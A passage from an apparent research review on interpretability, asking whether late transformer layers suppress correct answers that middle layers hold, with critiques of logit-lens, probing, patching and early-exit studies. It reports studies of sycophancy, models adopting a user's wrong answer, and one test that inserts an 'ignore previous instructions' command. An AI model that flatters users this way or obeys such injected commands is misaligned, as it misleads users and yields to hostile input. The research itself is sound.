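Halawi and colleagues argue that accuracy under the lens is still more meaningful than a probe's accuracy. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and a probe can search all of them for a direction that separates the classes, so it can reach high accuracy easily, especially on a simple task. The lens can't search, because it uses the same directions that the model uses to produce its output. A probe could therefore read any answer that the lens can, but not necessarily the reverse. This seems right, and it matters for correction, because if an answer already lies along an output direction, correction only has to keep the remaining layers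 from removing it. Calibration weakens the argument slightly, since it fits a threshold to the data at each layer, which makes the lens a little more like a probe.

### When the late change is what the user wants

A prompt that consistently calls vegetables "sport" could also be read as an instruction to use the words that way. Halawi and colleagues tested this by labelling film reviews "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative". Accuracy still declined in the late layers, but the middle layers did no better than chance, so their earlier success depended on the meaning of the label words. Perhaps the middle layers contain the answer the model would give without examples, and the late layers adjust that answer to fit the examples.

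Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task where that adjustment is correct. Their prompts contain sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=, and the intended answer is 7. Gemma-2-9B got 86% of these right after sixteen examples. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the outputs those heads produce on a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

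According to Ye and colleagues, earlier layers compute the ordinary sum and later heads add one. They found that the heads contribute different parts of this change, and that one of them lowers the score of the ordinary sum. Suppressing a true answer is part of doing the task here, so an intervention that protects whatever answer scores highest in the middle layers would make a model worse at following unusual examples.

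In other cases, nobody would want the model to follow the prompt. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues inserted a command to ignore previous instructions and output "none". Decoding GPT-NeoX-20B at layer 20 was again more accurate than running the whole model. We can't tell from the layers alone whether the model should follow the prompt, because that depends on what the user asked for.

### A reversal between two labels

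*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a much sharper reversal. Each prompt contains eight examples that all carry the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly all the prompts at layers 9 to 11, and on none by layer 14.

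This looks like suppression, but the measure covers only descriptions of dogs. The result would be the same if layers 9 to 11 favoured "dog" on every input, including descriptions of cats. Liu argues that a comparison with balanced examples rules out bias in the lens, since both conditions use the same lens and target word. But a constant preference for "dog" would give 100% in both conditions, and both reached about 100%. With balanced examples, accuracy then fell to 49%, so something in the late layers reduced the lead of "dog" even when the examples weren't misleading. Deng's polarity-controlled pairs would help here, because they test whether the preference for "dog" is stronger when the animal is a dog.

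Liu also used activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs at three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% that the correct labels produced. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers recovered 89% of the difference. These results show that the labels influence the answer through these layers, but not that the right answer was already there, because the patch brings in information from a prompt with correct labels. Three of the five patched layers in Llama also come before the layers where "dog" lost its lead.

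Liu tested a suspected cause more directly by zeroing the heads in Pythia-1B that most favoured "cat", but the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy on balanced prompts got worse. Other heads may carry the same information, or zeroing may put the network into an abnormal state, a problem that Halawi and colleagues also raise about their own ablations. Either way, the Pythia-1B result gives less reason than the GPT-J result to think that switching off a few heads would fix the error.

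Copying a single false label can't be the whole mechanism either. When Liu replaced "cat" with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", four models assigned those words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. The models seem to treat the labels in the examples as a list of permitted answers. If so, the late layers may be excluding "dog" because it isn't on that list, rather than because it is false.

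### Counting letters

In all of these experiments, the prompt contained a wrong answer or pattern that late attention could copy. A question about spelling contains neither, so it is a better test of whether late layers suppress correct answers in general. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. They used 10,000 prompts, with equal numbers of words containing the letter once, twice and three times. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly over the counts.

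Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the count from hidden states, and tested them on words absent from the training data. The probes were over 80% accurate at most layers in every model when applied to the last token of the word. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. They report that the probes could recover the count whether or not the model answered correctly, and conclude that the models represent the count but fail to use it.

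By the standard in *Overthinking the Truth*, this is the weaker kind of evidence. A hidden state might encode how a word is spelled without encoding how many times a letter occurs in it, and a probe trained on the letter "p" could learn to do the counting itself. The probes for single tokens were most accurate in the first few layers, at over 90%, which fits stored spelling at least as well as a completed count. The lower accuracy at the end of the prompt also suggests that the model fails to move some of the information to that position, in which case later layers couldn't suppress it there.

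The evidence for suppression comes from about 100 questions that the models answered wrongly. For these, Datta and colleagues decoded the hidden states and tracked a probability gap:

gap = P(answer the model gave) − P(correct answer)

The gap widened towards the end of the network, and they attributed the increase to particular components. In Qwen2.5-3B, the next-to-last MLP added about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer about 9, and the last MLP about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points, almost all of the late increase.

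Datta and colleagues describe the 7.5 points as probability that the last MLP takes from the correct answer, but the gap can widen without the correct answer losing any probability. Suppose that at a middle layer the wrong count has a probability of 2% and the correct one 1%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. By the last layer, the model has ruled out most of those tokens, and the two counts are at 60% and 30%. The gap has grown from 1 point to 30, although the correct count is thirty times more probable and the ratio between the two is unchanged. The argument for suppression rests on the gap's growth, which shows that the correct count's margin over the wrong one fell. It doesn't show that the correct count was ever ahead, which would require a negative gap.

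Selecting only wrong answers can also make the last MLP appear to suppress the truth when it doesn't. If the MLP raised and lowered the three counts' scores at random, it would sometimes decide which count won, so on the questions where a wrong count won, the random changes would have favoured that count on average. This is a particular worry for Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers were nearly uniform. Measuring the same gap on correct answers, between the answer given and a wrong one, would test for this. If the last MLP favours the answer given by a similar amount there, it is amplifying whichever count is ahead and has no particular tendency to suppress the truth.

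Activation patching gave some support for suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues found a late attention head that made the correct count less likely when they patched in its output from an uncorrupted prompt. The effect was about 10% to 15% of the difference between the corrupted and uncorrupted runs. But they selected prompt pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the uncorrupted prompt, so this result doesn't directly explain the wrong answers. If the last MLP overrides a correct count, replacing its output with its average over many prompts should raise accuracy well above 33%, but they didn't test this or any other correction. The same late pattern appeared in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned ones, so it isn't limited to two small models, but its cause hasn't been established in any of them.

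### When the text contradicts the image

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that take both images and text, comes closer to showing a correct answer in the lead and then restoring it. The researchers built a set of 5,969 questions about images, each with two short descriptions of the scene, one accurate and one containing a single false statement. For example, one question asks for the main colour of a yellow banana that the false description calls brown. To separate failures of perception from failures caused by the text, they analysed only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five with the accurate description, which left 2,506 questions for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

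At each layer l, they compared the answer that the image supports with the answer that the text supports:

M_l = log [ P_l(visual answer) / P_l(text answer) ]

A positive value means the visual answer is ahead. When LLaVA-1.6-7B answered correctly, the average stayed positive throughout. When it followed the false text, the average was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. In the banana case, "yellow" ranked first in the whole vocabulary by layers 19 to 21, so a top-five test would have detected it. "Brown" then took over, and "yellow" fell to about tenth place.

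Li and colleagues define a transition layer to mark where the change happens. They first find the layer at which the entropy of the decoded distribution (its spread over possible tokens) falls most sharply, usually 25% to 40% of the way through the model. From there on, they measure how much each layer's distribution differs from the next one's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The transition layer is the last one before the largest jump, and it can be found without knowing the right answer.

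Large jumps also occur when the model answers correctly, so the important difference is their direction. Li and colleagues averaged M over the layers before and after the transition. The average moved towards the text answer in 85% of the failures, and towards the visual answer in 89% of the correct answers given despite false text. The 85% includes any failure in which the average fell, even if the text answer was already ahead, as when M falls from −1 to −3. It therefore doesn't measure how often the visual answer was ahead first and then fell behind, although the average curve and the banana case do show that reversal.

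The early lead of the visual answer could also come from the model's prior knowledge rather than the image. Bananas are usually yellow, and a language model can know that without seeing one. If the true answers are on average more typical than the false ones Li and colleagues substituted, M would be positive before the model had used the image. They do report that "yellow" outranked "brown" even in the shallow layers, where lens readings are least reliable. Showing the model a brown banana with text that calls it yellow would separate the two explanations.

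### Restoring the earlier answer

Li and colleagues' correction, which they call CALRD, mixes the transition layer's logits back into the output. Let w be the top token at the transition layer. Its confidence c is its probability there, and its retention r measures how much of that probability survives to the last layer:

c = P_transition(w)

r = min(1, P_final(w) / c)

λ = c × (1 − r)

new logits = (1 − λ) × final logits + λ × transition-layer logits

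If the token loses probability, λ equals the amount lost. For example, a token that falls from 80% to 10% gives λ = 0.7, so the transition layer dominates the mixture. A token that falls from 20% to 10% gives λ = 0.1, and a token that keeps or gains probability gives λ = 0, which leaves the output unchanged. The method can't distinguish true answers from false ones, so it will also restore a high-probability wrong answer that the late layers had correctly suppressed.

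With greedy decoding, it raised accuracy on all five models. The first two columns give accuracy in percent without the correction:

| Model | Accurate text | False text | False text, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 50.7 | 39.6 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.7 | 36.2 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.9 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 75.6 | 77.4 |

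For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the gain is more than half of the drop caused by the false text, but for Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest model, it is only about an eighth. With the correction, LLaVA-1.5-7B did better on false text than it had done on accurate text without it, so some of its gain probably comes from something other than undoing the influence of the text. The correction also helped on a test of whether models report absent objects, which contains no misleading text. InstructBLIP's F1 score on that test, which combines precision and recall, rose from 80.0 to 85.4. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that late overrides are common even without misleading text, but mixing two layers' predictions might help for other reasons, much as averaging two noisy estimates does.

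The largest gains, up to 9.4 points, came from a second benchmark of yes-or-no questions with misleading text. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 27.7% to 36.4% there. Random guessing would score 50%, so any change that made the model rely less on the text would have raised its accuracy, whether or not it restored visual information. This objection is weaker for Qwen3-VL-8B, which rose from 60.3% to 63.7%, and for the open-ended questions in the table.

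The intervention therefore supports the view that the transition layer contains useful information that the output has lost, though it doesn't identify what overrides that information. Li and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers favour text because their training included far more text than images, but they don't test this. They did test parts of the correction on the open-ended questions with LLaVA-1.6-7B. Dropping confidence from the formula lowered accuracy from 49.5% to 47.3%, and dropping retention lowered it to 45.1%. Using a fixed layer three-quarters of the way up, the median position of the transition, gave 45.9%. The fixed layer kept only about half of the improvement because the layer with the most useful answer differs between questions.

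## The case that the correct answer rarely surfaces before the end

Most of the evidence that later layers suppress correct answers comes from prompts that contain something false, such as mislabelled examples or a wrong description of an image. On ordinary questions, which contain nothing false, a model that answers wrongly may never have favoured the right answer at any layer, and its last layers may do more good than harm. If so, most errors would have no earlier correct answer to restore, and stopping the computation early would usually make the model worse.

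### How late the correct answer appears

The largest set of measurements for this view comes from a single-author preprint by Gao, from June 2026. Gao uses the logit lens to track the first token of the correct answer, and defines its emergence layer as the first layer where it ranks in the top ten. If the token doesn't reach the top ten before the last layer, Gao records the last layer. The measurements cover all 817 TruthfulQA questions and six base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

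| Model | Layers | Average emergence layer | Not in the top ten before the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 30.8 | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 27.4 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 27.3 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.0 | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 29.4 | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 26.3 | 27.1% |

Gao calls this pattern late crystallization. On this account, a fact stays spread through the hidden state in a form the lens can't decode until the last layers turn it into a visible prediction. Mistral-7B fits the account poorly, since its correct tokens reached the top ten early on almost three quarters of the questions, at around layer 24 of 32 on average. Gao notes that Mistral uses a different kind of attention, but the models differ in many other ways too.

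The choice of ten as the cut-off doesn't explain the high figures. For Qwen2.5-7B, Gao repeated the count with other values of k:

| k | Not in the top k before the last layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% |
| 3 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 92.9% |
| 10 | 85.9% |
| 20 | 80.2% |
| 50 | 72.7% |
| 100 | 64.7% |

So the correct token reached the top five before the last layer on only 7.1% of the questions, and it never ranked first.

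To check that the plain lens wasn't causing this, Gao trained a tuned lens on 2,000 passages of Wikipedia text. It put the late share at 85.7%, almost the same as the plain lens's 85.9%. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the two lenses disagree about which questions are late. They gave the same emergence layer on 74.9% of the questions, so at most 74.9% were late under both. Two unrelated measurements with these totals would both call a question late

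0.859 × 0.857 = 73.6%

of the time, so the lenses agree hardly more than chance would predict. The averages point the same way. The few tokens that surfaced early did so at around layer 23 under the plain lens, but at around layer 8 under the tuned lens, where a high rank may reflect little more than how common a word is. The check supports the overall share but gives little reason to trust the reading for any one question.

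Gao also removed the model's final normalization, which left the late share unchanged, as expected, since rescaling a vector doesn't alter ranks. Multiplying the normalized vector by 1.5 raised the late share to 95.7%, which is harder to explain because this shouldn't alter any rank either. Gao interprets the increase as the normalization amplifying crystallization, but that doesn't explain how the ranks changed.

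### What the late share includes

In Qwen2.5-7B, a token that jumps from rank 5,000 to first place at the last layer gets an emergence layer of 28, and so does a token that finishes at rank 5,000. Only the first has crystallized, but the late share counts both. The models' accuracy suggests that many of the answers counted as late never surfaced. When Gao scored the true answer against the false ones listed for each question, the true one scored highest on 22% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B, 20% for Mistral-7B and 19% for Llama-3.1-8B. The study didn't limit the questions to facts the models had learned.

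In a control experiment in the same study, Gao measured emergence on a task that asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Only 0.5% of the answers were late in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% in Mistral-7B, which Gao takes as evidence that late emergence is specific to facts. All of the answers were late in Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B, but Gao leaves these two models out of the comparison, explaining that they can't do the task without examples. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a model that can't do a task at all from one that finds every answer at the last moment. Many TruthfulQA answers may likewise be counted as late because the model can't answer the question.

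Scoring only the first token adds another problem, because TruthfulQA's reference answers are mostly short sentences. For a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the reference answer starts with "The watermelon seeds", so its first token is "The". A model about to write "Nothing happens", which is also true, could rank "The" low at every layer and be counted as reaching the correct answer late.

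This also makes it hard to interpret the differences between topics. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers to questions about logical falsehoods emerged at layer 22.1 on average, while every answer about history, psychology or weather was late. Gao concludes that models compute some answers at middle layers but can't make memorized facts explicit until the end. That could be right, but the same pattern would appear if answers about logic began with more predictable words.

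The share of late answers was higher still on 1,200 MMLU questions, at 98.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. On the same benchmark, however, Gupta and colleagues found that the option letters reached the top ranks within the first half of Pythia-6.9B. The different models may explain this, but it is more likely that Gao tracked the text of the answer, or used a prompt that didn't lead the model to reply with a letter. The share of late answers depends heavily on which token one counts as the answer.

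The late share also depends on how the model was trained. In a pilot test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions, the late share on TruthfulQA fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. On the other 62.7% of questions, the correct token reached the top ten at around layer 24 of 28 on average. The tuned model may be better at answering these questions, or it may just start its answers in the form the benchmark uses. Either way, 37.3% is the more relevant figure for the chat models people use, and it doesn't support the claim that correct answers rarely surface before the last layer.

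### Why 7.1% and 56.71% can both be right

Jiang and colleagues found the correct token in the top five at the best middle layer on 56.71% of failed prompts, averaged over relations. Gao's equivalent figure is 7.1%. Their counting methods don't explain the difference, because Gao's method accepts any layer before the last and is therefore more lenient.

The questions explain more of the difference in results. Jiang and colleagues studied known-fact errors, so the model could usually retrieve the fact. Their prompts stop just before the answer, which makes its first token a natural next word, and some of their relations have very few plausible answers. They also used a chat model, whereas Gao's main results come from base models. Each difference should raise the share of correct tokens in the top five. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, but Gao's pilot suggests that instruction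 tuning could account for a good part of the increase.

When Llama-2-7B-chat answered correctly, the correct token was in the top five at the best middle layer on 93.21% of prompts. So when the model knows a fact and the prompt calls for it as the next word, the fact usually becomes visible before the last layer.

### Finding the answer without the output vocabulary

Since the lens may be at fault, looking for the answer in another way helps. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four instruction-tuned models 2,256 questions whose answers recur, such as which country a person is a citizen of. At each layer, Rana averaged the hidden states for all questions to which the model gave the same answer, and called this average the answer's centroid. Then, on questions about other people and places, Rana checked whether the hidden state was nearest the centroid of the answer the model went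 on to give.

In the tuned versions of two of Gao's models, one could usually identify the model's final answer well before the last layer. The share of cases in which this was possible rose with depth and jumped at a single layer in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 28% to 67% at layer 20 of 28.

There seems to be little to recover before the jump. On questions that the models had answered wrongly, Rana shifted the hidden state by the difference between the right answer's centroid and the given answer's. Shifts made before the jump corrected at most 1% of the errors. Shifts made 90% of the way through the network corrected 83% to 97%, although a large shift that close to the output may simply insert the answer. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites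 anything added there earlier, but hasn't tested this.

Rana also separated near misses from gaps in knowledge. A near miss is a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right as multiple choice in at least three of four orderings of the four options. Near misses made up 60% of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and 52% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B, which is about what guessing would produce. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 in near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 in gaps, which isn't much better than chance among 10 to 24 candidates.

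For roughly half of the errors in the three larger models, then, the right answer ranked near the top in the middle of the network. Rana describes it as a close runner-up, but a median rank of 1 means that in at least one model it ranked first in at least half of the near misses. In those cases, the model seems to have favored the right answer and later moved away from it. Some of these first-place rankings will be noise, because the nearest centroid at that layer matched the model's eventual answer on only 67% to 83% of questions. The right answer's rank in the final output also separated near misses from gaps about as well as its rank at the jump did, which suggests that the late layers often leave the right answer near the top.

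### Late layers that correct a wrong preference

The late layers may be the reason a model's final answer is right. Deng applied the polarity-controlled pairs, near-identical prompts with opposite right answers, to 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main set has 278 pairs, and the models got at least 97% of them right. Yet in a pattern Deng calls a wrong-dip, the comparison between the two prompts often favoured the wrong answer in the middle layers before the late layers reversed it.

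As with the two-label tasks of Huang and colleagues, a preference that drifted randomly from layer to layer would also produce some reversals, so the lens readings alone don't show that the late layers corrected anything.

Deng therefore moved hidden states from the middle layers into a neutral prompt to see what the model would do with them. These states pushed the larger Qwen2.5 models towards the wrong answer but hardly did so in Llama-3-8B. The plain lens had shown an average dip of 0.72 in Llama-3-8B, but the transplanted states gave 0.023, so nearly all of the apparent dip came from the lens.

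In a second experiment, Deng reduced what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream, in steps down to zero, and recorded which answers changed. When these layers added nothing in Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed for 11.0% of pairs in the third with the largest dips and for none in the third with the smallest. The figures were 29.3% and 3.4% on 200 other pairs, about who did what to whom, and 48% and 0% on a smaller set of short scenarios, in which Deng scored whole phrases as answers. This is good evidence that some right answers depend on the late layers, but most in the main set don't, since accuracy there fell only from 98% to 95% with roughly the last four layers contributing nothing.

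How much a model relies on late correction varies with its training. Instruction tuning enlarged the dip in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more but slightly reduced it in Llama-3-8B. When Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give correct outputs, accuracy on new pairs rose from 96.7% to 100%, but the dip also grew, from 0.230 to 0.378, meaning that the middle layers leaned further toward the wrong answers than before.

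The models made too few errors on these prompts for the study to measure how often a wrong final answer follows a right one in an earlier layer. The study does show that any method that restores the answer ranked highest in the middle layers would turn some right answers into wrong ones.

### Does a user's opinion erase an answer or stop it from forming?

Language models often agree with a user who is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. These cases are a natural place to look for suppressed correct answers, because the model might well have answered correctly if the user had said nothing. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of similar size MMLU questions along with a user's endorsement of a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time.

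To see when the preference changed, they decoded each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the logit lens and gave each option x a score based on the logits of the four letters:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The score is 1 for the leading letter and 0 for the last. In the first ten layers, neither the correct letter nor the user's had a clear advantage, with or without the opinion. From about layer 16, the correct letter pulled ahead when there was no opinion, and the user's letter pulled ahead when there was one. With the opinion, the influence of the user's letter became dominant at around layer 19, and the correct letter never gained a strong lead before then.

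This looks more like a correct answer that failed to form than one that the late layers overrode, despite the word "overridden" in the title. Wang and colleagues write that the opinion prevents the preference for the correct answer from emerging. The curves are averages, though, so the correct letter could have led first on a minority of questions. If it led on a fifth of the failures and trailed on the rest, the average would still show no lead.

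Wang and colleagues then used activation patching. Moving a hidden state from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced agreement with the user by 36% in Llama, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. They present this as proof that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. But they patched Llama at layer 32 of 32, after which only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix remain, so the swap largely replaces one prompt's answer with the other's. It would succeed whether the opinion had erased a formed answer or stopped it from forming, and it can't show where the change began. In Qwen2.5-7B they patched layer 27 of 28, which has almost the same problem. Patching each layer from 10 to 20 in turn would have told us more.

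A tuned-lens study gives a similar picture. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared the answer a model gave without any suggestion with the one it gave after a user or an authority had suggested a wrong answer. For each layer, at the first token of the reply, they computed

difference = logit of the original answer − logit of the answer given after the suggestion

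In Qwen2.5-7B without a suggestion, the difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply. With a suggestion, the final layer already favored the suggested answer before the model had written anything. Feng and colleagues describe answers that gain little support early and a lot later. They don't describe the original answer leading early and then losing that lead, but they used the tuned lens, which can hide such a lead.

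The original answer was also often wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer directly, it adopted the user's suggestion on 50.5% of the questions it had originally got right and 72.6% of those it had got wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 38.3% and 53.8%. When a model had been wrong from the start, the user's suggestion probably had no correct answer to displace, so counting sycophantic replies overstates how many correct answers could have been suppressed.

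Feng and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before answering, which reduced the rates for questions originally answered correctly to 25.1% and 8.2%. They cut each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and measured the same difference at each cut. In cases where the model had kept its original answer when replying directly but switched to the suggested one after reasoning, the hidden states favoured the original answer at the start and moved towards the suggested one as the text went on. The model did lose an answer it had favoured in these cases, but over many tokens. Restoring a middle layer's prediction at the final token wouldn't bring that answer back, because by then the input includes the reasoning that leads to the wrong one.

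### Stopping early

If middle layers often held better answers than the output, stopping at one should reduce accuracy only slightly or even improve it. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's depth one can skip under ideal conditions. They assumed an oracle that gives, for every token, the similarity between each layer's decoded logits and the final ones. The model stops at a layer if the similarity exceeds a threshold. They then searched for the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points.

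| Model | MMLU accuracy, all layers | MMLU accuracy, early exit | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

On MMLU, Llama-3-8B skipped 0.18% of its layers, or one layer on about one token in seventeen. Looser thresholds allowed more skipping but severely reduced accuracy in a test on Qwen3-8B. Even Llama-2-7B could skip only about one and a half of its 32 layers on average. Halawi and colleagues had found that decoding that model at layer 19 gave better results than running all its layers, but their prompts contained false labels and they used calibrated accuracy.

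These results are good evidence that stopping early makes current models worse on ordinary questions. They are weaker evidence that no earlier layer had the right answer when the output is wrong, because the oracle measures only how close a layer is to the final output. If a middle layer has the right answer and the output is wrong, their logits may well differ, and the oracle would skip that layer. In long solutions, one bad token can also make everything after it wrong. Since Wei and colleagues used 100 questions from each benchmark, a difference of two or three points is only two or three questions.

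*When Less Compute Is More* (2026) tested three pretrained models that detect outliers in data, none of them language models. Choosing the best exit layer for each dataset after seeing the results improved average performance over the last layer by 4.7% to 7.3%. Because this method picks the best layer with hindsight, it can never do worse than the last layer, and its gains are an upper limit on what a real method could achieve by choosing one layer per dataset.

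Wei and colleagues also found that training tends to make early exit harder. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers' outputs became less like the final output as training went on. In Qwen3-4B, the logits came to resemble the final ones at a later layer in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao's pilot, in which instruction tuning made correct answers surface earlier, because the two studies measure different things. A correct token can enter the top ten at a layer whose overall distribution is still far from the final one.

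A middle layer can rank the right answer first on many of the questions a model gets wrong and still be less accurate overall than the final layer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. At some middle layer, the right answer ranks first on 4 of the 20 errors, but a wrong answer ranks first on 8 of the 80 questions the model finally gets right. Using that layer's answer every time would lower the score to 76. Using it only on those 4 errors would raise the score to 84, but this requires a way to recognize them without knowing the right answer.

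## Whether an answer the lens cannot see is absent

Jiang and colleagues took a low probability at every layer to mean that the model had never extracted the fact. Gao, who found correct answers near the top even less often, concluded that the fact was there in a form the lens couldn't decode. The lens can't show which explanation is right, because it gives "mathematics" a high score only if the hidden state points in the direction that the output layer uses for that word. A layer could encode the same answer in another direction, and a later layer could convert it to the one the output layer uses.

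Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a hidden state to contain an answer. An answer is present if some procedure, however elaborate, could recover it from the hidden state. This requirement is so weak that, after "What is 17 times 23?", a state that encodes only the two numbers and the word "times" meets it, since anyone with a calculator could work out 391. An answer is readable if a simple method can recover it. Any claim that an answer is readable has to name the method, because a probe may succeed where the lens fails. An answer is used if changing the part of the hidden state that encodes it changes what the model writes.

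### Answers that a model recognizes but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model stores but doesn't express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Given a question, a list of plausible answers and some way of using the model to score each answer, they compute

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

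If K is 1, every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and the model counts as knowing the fact fully. K can be compared between external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and internal scores, which can also use its hidden states. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and a proposed answer.

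Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the reference answer if it was missing, and used another language model to judge which answers were correct. The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

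In one example, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When asked whether each answer was true, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers, so its K was 8/8, compared with 3/8 for the generation probability and 5/8 for the true-or-false question.

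However, both correct answers share a word with the question. A probe trained on other manufacturer questions could learn that such answers are usually right, even if the model doesn't encode who makes the bus. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the training data, but the probe could still have learned general cues like this one. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, unlike the external scores, so some of the 40% may come from that training rather than from the hidden states.

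Their most surprising result concerns answers that the model never wrote. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't generated it once. An answer with probability p fails to appear in 1,000 independent samples with probability

(1 − p)^1000

which is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so most of these answers probably had an even lower probability. The probe can't simply have been tracking how likely the model was to generate an answer, since that would have put these answers near the bottom. Under a stricter count, which required that no correct answer appear in any wording, the share was 7.2%. That is about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong. On the other seven in eight, the probe didn't put the right answer first either.

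Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it because the answer itself is a cue. To produce "Volvo Buses", the model must pick the first token from its whole vocabulary using only the question. When the prompt includes "Volvo Buses", the layers can retrieve what the model stores about that company and compare it with the question. A single unlikely token can also keep a familiar name out of 1,000 samples, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Recognition has an advantage even in the model's own outputs, where the true-or-false score beat the generation probability in every setting.

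*Inside-Out* is therefore good evidence that these models store more facts than they express, but it doesn't show that the middle layers form the answer when the model reads only the question. The hidden states it tested came from prompts that already contained the answer. This limits how the finding can be used. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but a method that only chooses among the model's own samples can't find answers the model never samples.

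### An answer that reaches the last layer

A better test would find the answer in a hidden state when the prompt has not proposed it as the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with a task in which the prompt states the value it later asks for. The prompt might set KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then ask for KEY1. The filler repeats "banana" twelve times to make that wrong answer more likely. In a harder version, the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. The paper calls a wrong answer here a procedural hallucination, because the model fails to follow the instruction even though the prompt contains the answer.

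They ran 800 trials in each setting with Qwen2.5-3B and trained linear probes on half of the trials to predict the correct word from the hidden state at the last position. They then tested the probes on trials from the other half in which the model had chosen a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates. Chance accuracy for the probes is about 2%.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe on errors, middle layer | Probe on errors, final layer |
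|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 0.200 | 0.083 | 0.739 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.390 |
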